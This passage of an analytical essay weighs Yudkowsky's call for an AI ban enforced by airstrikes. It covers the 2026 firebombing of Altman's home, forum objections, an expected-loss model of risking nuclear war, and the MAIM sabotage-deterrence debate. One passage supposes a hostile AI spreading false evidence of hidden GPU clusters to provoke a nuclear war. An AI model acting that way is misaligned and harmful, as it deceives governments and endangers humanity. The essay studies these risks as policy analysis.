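The charge about individuals became more urgent in April 2026. *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), an FBI agent's sworn statement, alleges that Daniel Moreno-Gama threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighbouring houses in San Francisco at about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April. It set fire to the top of a driveway gate and injured nobody. At about 5 a.m. he allegedly struck the glass doors of a company's headquarters with a chair and told security staff that he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there with incendiary devices and a jug of kerosene. Villalobos doesn't name the victims, but Altman and OpenAI confirmed that they were the targets, as Newsmax reported in *Attempted Murder Charge in Attack on OpenAI CEO Home* (2026).

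Federal prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, with attempting to destroy property using explosives and with possessing an unregistered firearm, a term that in American law includes incendiary devices. California prosecutors charged him with attempted arson and with attempting to murder Altman and a security guard. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that he could be sentenced to 19 years to life on the state charges.

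He pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. At a hearing on 8 July, his lawyer said he had acute psychosis at the time and was now being treated, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. Police had also been investigating whether he had help, and in June they were trying to identify a woman who had phoned his hotel, according to Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026).

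The best evidence of his motive is a document that police found on him. In it, according to Villalobos, he opposed AI and the executives of AI companies, said that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and listed what appeared to be the names and addresses of other executives and investors. One part had "our impending extinction" in its title. He also wrote that if he was going to advocate killing, he had to "lead by example". So he apparently connected the attack with the belief that AI would wipe out humanity. His lawyer's account of psychosis doesn't contradict this, since an ill person can act on a belief that healthy people also hold.

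Investigators did not publicly link the attack to the TIME essay when they announced the charges. Villalobos does not mention the essay or its author, and neither does *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. The office said it would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that the defendant had meant to change public policy or coerce officials.

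Commentators were quicker to assign blame, and Wright (2026), in *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack*, collected several of their statements. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter against AI alarmism, read some of the suspect's Discord posts and concluded that talk of existential risk had shaped a long radicalisation. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said that the ideas of "the Doomers" had consequences. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the attack the logical outcome of the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The blog post *It's going to get ugly on the AI front* (2026) described the suspect as a reader of Yudkowsky and also cited the book's title.

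That is some evidence of Yudkowsky's influence, but it doesn't show that his writing caused the attack, let alone that the airstrike clause or the nuclear-exchange passage did. The suspect had also spent time around other people worried about AI. The campaign group PauseAI told reporters that he had no role in the group but had joined its Discord forum about two years earlier. He had posted about 34 messages there. None explicitly called for violence, though one had been flagged as "ambiguous".

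### Why Yudkowsky thinks such attacks cannot work

Yudkowsky wrote *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* partly to answer people who thought that anyone who believed AI would cause extinction ought to favour violence. He spends much of his reply arguing that attacking one part of the AI industry would not amount to a worldwide ban, because the rest would carry on. If Demis Hassabis tried to shut down Google DeepMind, which he runs, Google would replace him. If Google's founders closed all its AI research, the researchers would go to other companies. If a government ruined one company, the others would buy its share of the chips, because Nvidia already sells every one it can make. And no researcher holds a unique secret, so if the person about to make the next advance died, someone else would make another a few months later.

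Yudkowsky says that partial success counts in some causes, but not in stopping AI. Blocking one coal plant leaves the world slightly cooler, but he argues that stopping 5 per cent of AI research would only delay everyone's death a little, not save 5 per cent of humanity. He also says violence would lose the movement public sympathy. He compares violence to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which would not work however certain the parent was of the diagnosis.

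Some commenters thought he had overstated his case. One argued that slowing a leading company could allow months more for legislation or alignment research. The commenter meant lawful local efforts, but if delay has any value, an action that cannot stop AI can still make a difference. Another replied that political violence makes it harder to build the coalition a global ban requires. This is the better argument against attacks because it holds even if delay is valuable.

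The evidence on public sympathy is limited. Yudkowsky cites statistics showing that nonviolent movements succeed more often, but gives no source. A commenter who had reviewed the research was 80 per cent confident that violent protests don't work and 90 per cent confident that peaceful ones do. A 2021 meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues pooled experiments in which people read news articles about protests and then rated the cause. Nonviolent protest raised support by about a quarter of a standard deviation, while violent protest had no clear effect. Another commenter objected that successful violent groups can intimidate people into not calling them violent, which such experiments would miss. Reading about a protest is also quite different from reading about an attempted murder, though it would be surprising if attempted murder won more support.

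Other readers wanted him to say that such attacks are wrong, not only that they fail. Because he argued that they fail, people on Twitter concluded that he would approve of them if they worked. He denied this and pointed to his older essay, *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*. He also wrote in the 2026 essay that he wanted Altman to have no "fire in the night" to fear. But he devoted most of that essay to arguing that violence is useless, presumably because someone considering an attack has already rejected the moral argument.

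### Whether the warning itself gives a motive

None of this fully answers the objection that telling people extinction is near gives some of them a motive for violence, whatever the author says next. Someone who believes that a few executives are about to kill his family has a reason to be desperate that someone worried about copyright does not. He may accept the premise and ignore the strategic advice, especially if he is ill. A commenter suggested the attacker might have reasoned that because Altman was part of the race, getting rid of him would gain time. Yudkowsky would say this reasoning misunderstands the industry, but someone could still act on it.

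Yudkowsky accepts that leaders have some responsibility to ask their followers to behave, and says that they do ask. He says they cannot succeed every time because mental illness is so common. He argues that a society that let "the whim of any madman" decide what people may discuss could not debate any serious danger, and he thinks AI is already dangerous enough to make that debate essential.

This is a good reply to anyone who wants the warnings to stop, but it doesn't show that the warnings have no effect. Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that calling law and treaty "violence" might "encourage actual terrorism", so he too believes that words can influence violent people. Wright doesn't hold people morally responsible for acts their words provoked if they neither espoused those acts nor meant to encourage them. But he thinks it is legitimate to ask whether some kinds of speech make violence more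 likely, because the answer could help conscientious people choose their words.

Wright also doubts that Yudkowsky's arguments deserve more of the blame than the belief that rich people are keeping those arguments from a fair hearing. He mentions the $50 million that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave to a political group that fights AI regulation. Wright acknowledges that this is speculation, and the opposite view is also speculative.

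The objection applies to everyone who says that AI could cause extinction, including people who have never mentioned an airstrike. Removing the airstrike clause from the TIME essay would leave the supposed motive for violence in place. One fair criticism of the essay is that it predicts everyone's death without telling readers not to attack anybody. Its proposals are all for governments, and Yudkowsky rejected private violence in his note the next day, but a sentence saying so in the essay would have reached more people.

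### States and everyone else

Some commenters on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* accepted that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism, but denied that this is the difference between state and private force. One cited the English Civil War, arguing that Parliament's force against Charles I was legitimate because it upheld norms the king was violating, not because Parliament had official standing. The commenter also declined to hope that sane people would refrain from acting against those who seemed to be trying to kill everyone.

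The example of a Parliament that raises an army in the name of known rules could help the case for Yudkowsky's coalition, which would also have to claim legitimacy without a formal right to rule the country it attacks. But it does little to justify a lone attacker who picks his own targets, and Parliament's legitimacy would not make an attack on Altman any more effective.

Another commenter asked what should happen "when the Law refuses to act", given how much money the industry can spend on politics. Someone replied that anyone using private force would have to defeat the American and Chinese militaries, which treat protecting AI development as a priority, and that winning the argument in the legislature would be much easier.

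A commenter living in Russia found the distinction unintuitive because, the commenter wrote, Russian laws are so broad that everybody breaks some of them, which lets the government punish whomever it likes and call the result the rule of law. Yudkowsky had allowed for this by limiting his description to well-run states, but the problem remains for a worldwide ban, which would also have to operate in badly run states. The commenter thought such a ban might work in Russia anyway. When the government failed to block VPNs, which people use to get around censorship, it ordered technology companies to block customers who used them, and the companies complied.

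## Whether accepting nuclear risk could be sound policy

Under Yudkowsky's policy, the allies would threaten to bomb a datacenter even if doing so risked nuclear retaliation. Some critics on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the threat would fail. Others distrusted the kind of reasoning that leads to such a policy.

### The brinkmanship objection

titotal wrote the post on brinkmanship for people who take extinction by AI seriously but think it far from certain. Its main argument is that such threats do not work. Suppose Xi Jinping gave the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI and ban AI research, and promised airstrikes on Silicon Valley otherwise. titotal put the chance that the Americans would comply below 1 per cent. They would suspect a bluff, and they would expect more ultimatums if they gave in, from China and from any other country that had seen the tactic work. They might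 speed up their AI research in the hope of a defence against nuclear weapons, neglect safety in the process, and hide their datacentres from aircraft. When the six months were over, China would have to back down or bomb California. titotal thought a treaty would change little, because a nuclear-armed country that neither signed nor negotiated would leave the allies in the same position as China.

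The example makes the policy look worse than it should, because it doesn't include China closing its own datacentres. The allied countries in Yudkowsky's proposal would have stopped their own training runs, so a country that gave in would not fall behind them. That makes giving in easier, but perhaps not easy enough for a government that considers the danger imaginary and sees only foreigners threatening to bomb it.

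titotal also doubted that a world willing to make such threats would need them. Governments that frightened could spend billions or even trillions on alignment research, and could cut a defiant country off from chips, trade and perhaps the internet. AI would then be less dangerous than it is now, and a nuclear risk harder to justify. This is plausible for AI in general but less so for the one datacenter in dispute, since a country can ignore other people's safety research. And the risk clause applies only "if that's what it takes", so the allies would try sanctions first anyway.

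The post makes its moral argument through a hypothetical case without nuclear weapons. titotal imagined that Uganda builds an AI to find a cure for a disease, and that countries with which it has no treaty order it to stop and then bomb it. titotal considered this wrong even if the outsiders compensated Uganda in some other way. Yudkowsky's tentative exemption for AI trained only on biology might have spared this project.

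Finally, titotal worried that a hostile AI might want a nuclear war if it could survive one. It could provoke the allies into attacking by spreading false evidence of hidden GPU clusters in Russia, which governments might believe, as they once believed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. If an AI could do this, the ban would already have failed. But the allies could also be misled without AI, because people can plant false evidence and intelligence services can make such mistakes on their own.

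One commenter replied that people were reading far too much into a remark about enforcing a treaty, since countries often back treaties with force. Another answered that most treaties rely on milder consequences, such as economic sanctions or the other members no longer keeping their side of the bargain.

### The charge of naive utilitarianism

In his comment on the TIME essay, David Mathers also warned against naive utilitarianism, the habit of doing something that sounds crazy because a quick expected-value calculation favours it. He thought it was time to take the case against it seriously, since a prominent member of the community was asking governments to commit to such attacks.

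A supporter of the policy agreed with the warning but thought it did not apply here. The supporter wrote that international treaties "with teeth" might be necessary, and that saying so did not justify every other idea that sounded equally extreme. Someone else objected that bombing a country that never signed is not treaty enforcement, and that "with teeth" disguised a proposal for war. Daniel Eth answered with the Biological Weapons Convention. He thought its members might plausibly go as far as military force against a country that stayed out of the convention and then flagrantly did what it forbids, and that its early supporters would have imagined this. The convention only lets members complain to the UN Security Council, so Eth's point concerns what people would tolerate in an extreme case, not what they agreed to.

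Devin Kalish offered a better comparison, Article 5 of the NATO treaty, under which members treat an attack on one as an attack on all. Letting an enemy occupy one small member would surely be less bad than a global nuclear war, yet supporters of Article 5 accept the risk of that war because a believable promise to defend every member makes an invasion unlikely. Kalish called this non-naive consequentialism, which judges the promise by what it prevents, even if keeping it would look like a mistake once an attack came. Kalish still found parts of Yudkowsky's plan troubling, because it requires a stricter international order than the world has ever had and Yudkowsky hadn't said which countries would have to join before the alliance could claim any authority over the rest.

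Another forum member argued that experts whose estimates are far from everyone else's should be wary of extreme action, even if they have already adjusted for the disagreement. Otherwise, a single expert with extreme enough views will be enough to cause something extreme that most experts think will do harm. The member considered this much less of a problem for Yudkowsky's essay because he was advising governments, which would also hear from experts closer to the middle. That clears him of acting rashly on his own estimate, but it doesn't show that a government would be wise to take his advice.

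### A comparison of expected losses

A simple model shows which beliefs make the strike look sensible. Count the deaths of everyone now alive as a loss of 1, and define:

- *p*: the chance that the datacenter causes human extinction if the allies leave it alone
- *r*: the chance of extinction from AI after a strike
- *q*: the chance that the strike brings a full nuclear exchange
- *d*: the share of humanity that dies in the exchange
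- *v*: how bad extinction is, compared with the deaths of everyone alive

If the allies do nothing, the expected loss is *pv*. If they strike, it is *rv* + *qd*. The strike therefore has the lower expected loss when

(*p* − *r*)*v* > *qd*.

This is the earlier condition *aE* > *bN* in more detail, with *p* − *r* in place of *a*.

Suppose that a strike removes the danger from AI completely (*r* = 0) but has a one in five chance of causing a full nuclear exchange (*q* = 0.2), which would kill half of humanity (*d* = 0.5). If extinction is no worse than the deaths of everyone alive (*v* = 1), the strike is worth it once *p* exceeds 0.1. If extinction is a hundred times as bad because it also prevents all future generations (*v* = 100), *p* only has to exceed 0.001. These figures are hypothetical and show how much the threshold for *p* depends on *v*.

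| Assumptions | Strike has the lower expected loss if *p* is above |
|---|---|
| *r* = 0, *q* = 0.2, *d* = 0.5, *v* = 1 | 0.1 |
| Same, but *v* = 100 | 0.001 |
| Same as the first row, but *q* = 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Same as the first row, but a full exchange is certain (*q* = 1) | 0.5 |
| Same as the first row, but the strike removes only half the danger (*r* = *p*/2) | 0.2 |

If the strike removes none of the danger, no value of *p* justifies it.

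One can work out *d* from published estimates. In 2022, researchers combined climate, crop and fishery models and estimated that a 4,400-warhead war between the United States and its allies on one side and Russia on the other would kill 360 million people directly. Soot from burning cities would then block sunlight for years, and about 5.3 billion more people would have no food by the end of the second year. The countries in the model had 6.7 billion inhabitants, so *d* comes to about 0.85. That raises the threshold in the first row of the table from 0.1 to 0.17.

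The famine figure depends on the researchers' assumptions that international trade in food stops and that people eat half of the grain now fed to livestock. It also depends on how much soot reaches the upper atmosphere, which is uncertain. The risk clause also covers smaller exchanges. In the smallest war the researchers modelled, India and Pakistan use 100 small warheads, and about 4 per cent of humanity dies, either directly or from famine. With *d* that low, the threshold drops below 0.01. The size of the war the allies expect therefore matters about as much as how likely they think it is.

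### Which disagreements matter

The forum member justsaying put the chance of extinction by AI under current policies below 20 per cent and therefore called the plan "absolutely insane". Someone replied that even a 15 per cent chance should make people drastically more scared of AI than of nuclear war. Another person suggested that the proposals could be roughly proportionate if the chance were 10 to 20 per cent, and told critics to do the maths.

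On the illustrative figures, a *p* of 0.2 would favour the strike. But justsaying had in mind the United States bombing Chinese datacentres. If that had an even chance of causing a full exchange that killed 85 per cent of humanity, *p* would have to exceed 0.42 to favour the strike, so a *p* of 0.2 would support justsaying's verdict. Another commenter in the thread asked for the missing numbers: how likely a large nuclear war would be after such a strike, and how much of the AI risk the strike would remove.

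*p* also differs from a person's overall estimate of extinction by AI, which covers every project in the world over many years rather than one datacenter. Someone who gives AI a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone might give a particular training run a 1 per cent chance or less. If other countries' datacenters keep running, most of the danger remains after the strike and belongs in *r*. The case for bombing is strongest if a worldwide ban already works and a single country is breaking it, as in Yudkowsky's North Korean example.

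Beliefs about *v* can outweigh all of this. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war removes all future generations. He expected most people to think the opposite. In the model, Parfit's view puts *v* well above 2. Yudkowsky's deleted tweet suggests that he also sets *v* high, because he was content with enough survivors to start again.

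If *v* is very high, almost any suspicion of extinction would justify a strike. With *v* = 1,000,000 and the other figures as in the first row, one chance in ten million is enough. Mathers's warning fully applies here, because nobody can tell one chance in ten million from one in ten billion, and a government could produce such a number for almost any attack it already wanted to make.

A high *v* also makes nuclear war look worse, though, if the war could itself lead to extinction. Let *e* be the chance that it does, for example because civilisation collapses and the survivors die out later. The expected loss from an exchange is then (1 − *e*)*d* + *ev* instead of *d*. If *e* is 0.01, the threshold for *p* at *v* = 100 rises from 0.001 to 0.003, and if *e* is 0.1 it rises to about 0.021. However large *v* gets, *p* must exceed *r* + *qe*, so even someone who cares only about extinction needs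 to compare the two dangers. Recent models make extinction by nuclear war look very unlikely. Experts at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave median estimates of 1 per cent for extinction by nuclear weapons within the century, and 10 per cent for a nuclear catastrophe that killed a billion people.

If there is only an even chance that the suspected building contains a training cluster, the thresholds in the table double. Doing nothing also carries some nuclear risk, so *q* should stand for the risk a strike adds. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists preventive war among the catastrophes that an AI race could bring. A country that expects its rival's AI to dominate it has a motive to attack first, especially if the rival cannot credibly promise restraint. A ban that worked would remove this motive.

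Governments will not agree on *p*. One LessWrong commenter compared reckless AI development to juggling vials of smallpox in a crowded square, where nobody needs a precise estimate to see the danger. Someone replied that scientists have a well-tested theory of smallpox but nothing comparable for superintelligence, and that well-informed people disagree widely about superintelligence. An alliance might put *p* at 0.5 while the country it is about to bomb sincerely believes *p* is close to zero. That country will look for another explanation of the attack, probably a bid for power, and may therefore retaliate more readily.

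### Threats, and Schelling's account of risk

The comparison so far covers only a strike, but Yudkowsky proposed announcing one in advance so that nobody would have to carry it out. Suppose *p* is only 0.05 and the other figures are those in the first row of the table. Bombing the datacenter has an expected loss of 0.1 and leaving it alone has an expected loss of 0.05, so the allies should leave it alone. But suppose the country will certainly build without a threat and has a 20 per cent chance of building with one. The threat then has an expected loss of 0.02, even if the allies bomb every time the country builds. It can therefore make sense to threaten a strike that would not be worth carrying out, which is Kalish's point about NATO.

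But the other country can make the same calculation, and it may start building if it concludes that the allies would back down. If the threat fails to deter, the expected loss goes back up to 0.1, or higher if the country builds hurriedly and in secret, as titotal predicted. Allies who put *p* at 0.5 would not have this problem, because they would prefer to strike. Yudkowsky's policy is therefore more credible if governments come to share his confidence.

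In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling studied threats that nobody would want to carry out. A government can't easily convince an equally armed opponent that it would deliberately start a nuclear war, because it would be destroying itself. But it can take a step that might lead to war by accident or through a loss of control. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance. If one person in a rowing boat threatens to capsize it unless the other rows, the other may not believe the threat. But if the first person starts rocking the boat, the other may well row, since the boat could tip over without anyone deciding to capsize it. In a crisis between states, the danger comes from misread warnings, officers acting on their own, and leaders who do not know what they will do next, and each side hopes the other will find the shared risk unbearable first.

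Under Yudkowsky's policy, the allies promise to bomb the datacenter, but the result is uncertain because it depends on how the bombed country responds. Schelling saw an advantage in leaving the opponent the last clear chance to avoid disaster. The airstrike does this, because the other government would have to risk its own destruction to retaliate for the loss of a building. Schelling's theory therefore fits "some risk of nuclear exchange" well, but not the Russian example, in which retaliation is certain.

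This kind of threat works only if the danger is real, and the total risk grows with each confrontation. If each one carried a 5 per cent chance of nuclear war, ten would carry about a 40 per cent chance. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that making superhuman AI safe could take thirty years or more, so the allies might have to enforce the ban many times. Early successes could make later confrontations rarer by showing that the allies will enforce the ban, but a determined government could also learn from them how to hide its datacenter better.

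### Osirak and the Cuban missile crisis

Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor used a method similar to the proposed strike. Aircraft with conventional bombs destroyed the facility, near Baghdad, before it began operating, and no wider war followed. A forum member cited the raid to defend the TIME essay, but admitted they were not an expert and granted that "all bets are off" with nuclear-armed states. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the raid is no evidence about *q* in a confrontation with Russia or China.

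The raid bears more on *r*, though its lesson there is disputed. Defenders of the raid credit it with keeping Saddam Hussein from getting plutonium for a bomb. Critics argue that the reactor was badly suited to that purpose, and that the raid drove him to start a larger, secret programme based on enriching uranium. Inspectors uncovered the extent of that programme only after the Gulf War of 1991. If the critics are right, the raid made an Iraqi bomb more likely. A country that lost a datacenter could likewise spread its remaining chips over many smaller and better hidden sites. But it would need to replace the chips it lost, and an alliance that tracked every chip might be able to stop that.

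India's attacks on Pakistan are more relevant to nuclear retaliation. India bombed targets inside Pakistan in 2019 and again in May 2025, and neither country used its nuclear weapons. A conventional strike on a nuclear power therefore does not have to end in nuclear war. But India described its strikes as limited action against militants, and destroying a project on which a government had staked its future might provoke a much stronger response.

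During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear conflict at between a third and a half. He accepted that risk to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba, although they posed no threat of human extinction. Anyone who admires his handling of the crisis can't reject the risk clause merely because it means accepting some chance of nuclear war.

Kennedy's handling of the risk supports Yudkowsky less. Several advisers wanted to bomb the missile sites, but Kennedy chose a naval blockade, which gave the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev time to reconsider. Kennedy settled the crisis with a bargain, promising not to invade Cuba and secretly agreeing to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. The Americans also did not know that Soviet forces in Cuba already had short-range nuclear weapons, which those forces might have used if an airstrike had led to an invasion.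 A single peaceful ending does not show that the odds were good, since people would hardly cite the crisis as a success if it had ended in war.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI. They argued that one country's bid for superintelligence endangers all the others, because that country might lose control of its AI or use it to dominate them. Rivals therefore have reason to sabotage the project, and this threat should discourage anyone from starting one. They named this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

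MAIM includes the escalation ladder that the TIME essay lacks. States would start with covert sabotage, move to open cyberattacks, and only then consider attacking datacenters or targets unrelated to AI. Yudkowsky wants a coalition to stop everyone, including its own members, whereas MAIM is meant to lead the United States and China to build more capable AI slowly and safely, each under threat from the other. MAIM also relies on a risk of world war. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, sets out the argument that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops artificial superintelligence (ASI), that it will therefore act to prevent this, and that the United States will back down "rather than risk WW3".

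MIRI, Yudkowsky's own institute, compared the two ideas in *Refining MAIM* (2025), which begins with the airstrike clause and then tests MAIM against seven conditions for successful deterrence. A country must be unable to do the forbidden act without crossing a red line, and others must be able to monitor that line and communicate it clearly. They must also have the means and the will to carry out their threat. The threatened harm must outweigh what the country hopes to gain, and its leaders must respond to incentives.

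According to MIRI, MAIM's worst problem is the red line. Hendrycks suggested drawing it at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. MIRI considers this far too late, because such research could move too fast for rivals to detect it and respond. A country could also approach the line in small steps, none of which would clearly justify an attack.

MIRI also doubts that sabotage would do more than slow a project down. If somebody tampers with a model, its developers can return to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. It would be hard to hit enough of the hardware with missiles and drones if a country had spread it out. In tabletop exercises that the essay describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but neither stopped the other.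 The essay notes that this is a small sample. If a strike can only delay a project, it may not deter a state that hopes to dominate the world, and that state's rivals may have to threaten much broader attacks, which are more likely to escalate.

Some of this criticism applies to Yudkowsky's airstrike. The simple comparison with *r* = 0 assumes that bombing one datacenter ends the danger, and MIRI gives good reasons to doubt that. His plan has a better red line, because a large GPU cluster is easier to see than progress in automated research, and he would forbid it before anybody trained a dangerous model on it. MIRI recommends much the same change to MAIM, with red lines against making advanced chips or concentrating them in datacenters, though this would delay some of AI's benefits.

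Other writers make similar objections to MAIM. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argues that it lacks what made nuclear deterrence effective, since states would often be unsure what a rival was doing or who had carried out an attack. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that states would have more trouble observing each other's progress than Hendrycks and his co-authors admit. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) agrees that a balance of sabotage threats is stable only if each side can see and disrupt the other's work, but is more hopeful, noting that governments could improve both abilities.

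Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), military strategy specialists at the American research organisation RAND, assessed MAIM and its policy implications in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They were responding to Hendrycks and his co-authors, not to the TIME essay. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* quotes them as calling threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", and replies that they mistake self-defence for aggression, because a bid for dominance through superintelligence can itself count as an act of war. Yudkowsky could likewise argue that attacking a datacenter that might kill everyone is self-defence. Both arguments hold only if the danger is real, and the country threatened with sabotage or attack will probably deny that it is.

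The RAND writers have also proposed alternatives. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends replacing threats of preventive war with mutual restraint, assurances and greater resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) calls for making the United States harder to hurt however AI develops, without trying to limit the pace of progress.

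The political scientist James Fearon gives a reason to think that such measures might be enough between states. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, he argues that even a country with a huge lead in AI could not reliably destroy a well-prepared opponent's nuclear weapons or block a nuclear attack. Because the leading country could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival, the rival has less reason to bomb the leading country's datacenters preemptively. In the same volume, according to Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller warns that leaders act on what they believe about AI and may attack out of fear even if Fearon is right.

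Fearon's argument removes much of the motive for MAIM, which depends on the fear of being dominated. It does little to remove Yudkowsky's motive, because he expects a superintelligence to kill everyone, including the people who built it. A nuclear arsenal that deters other governments would not necessarily deter a machine that nobody controls.
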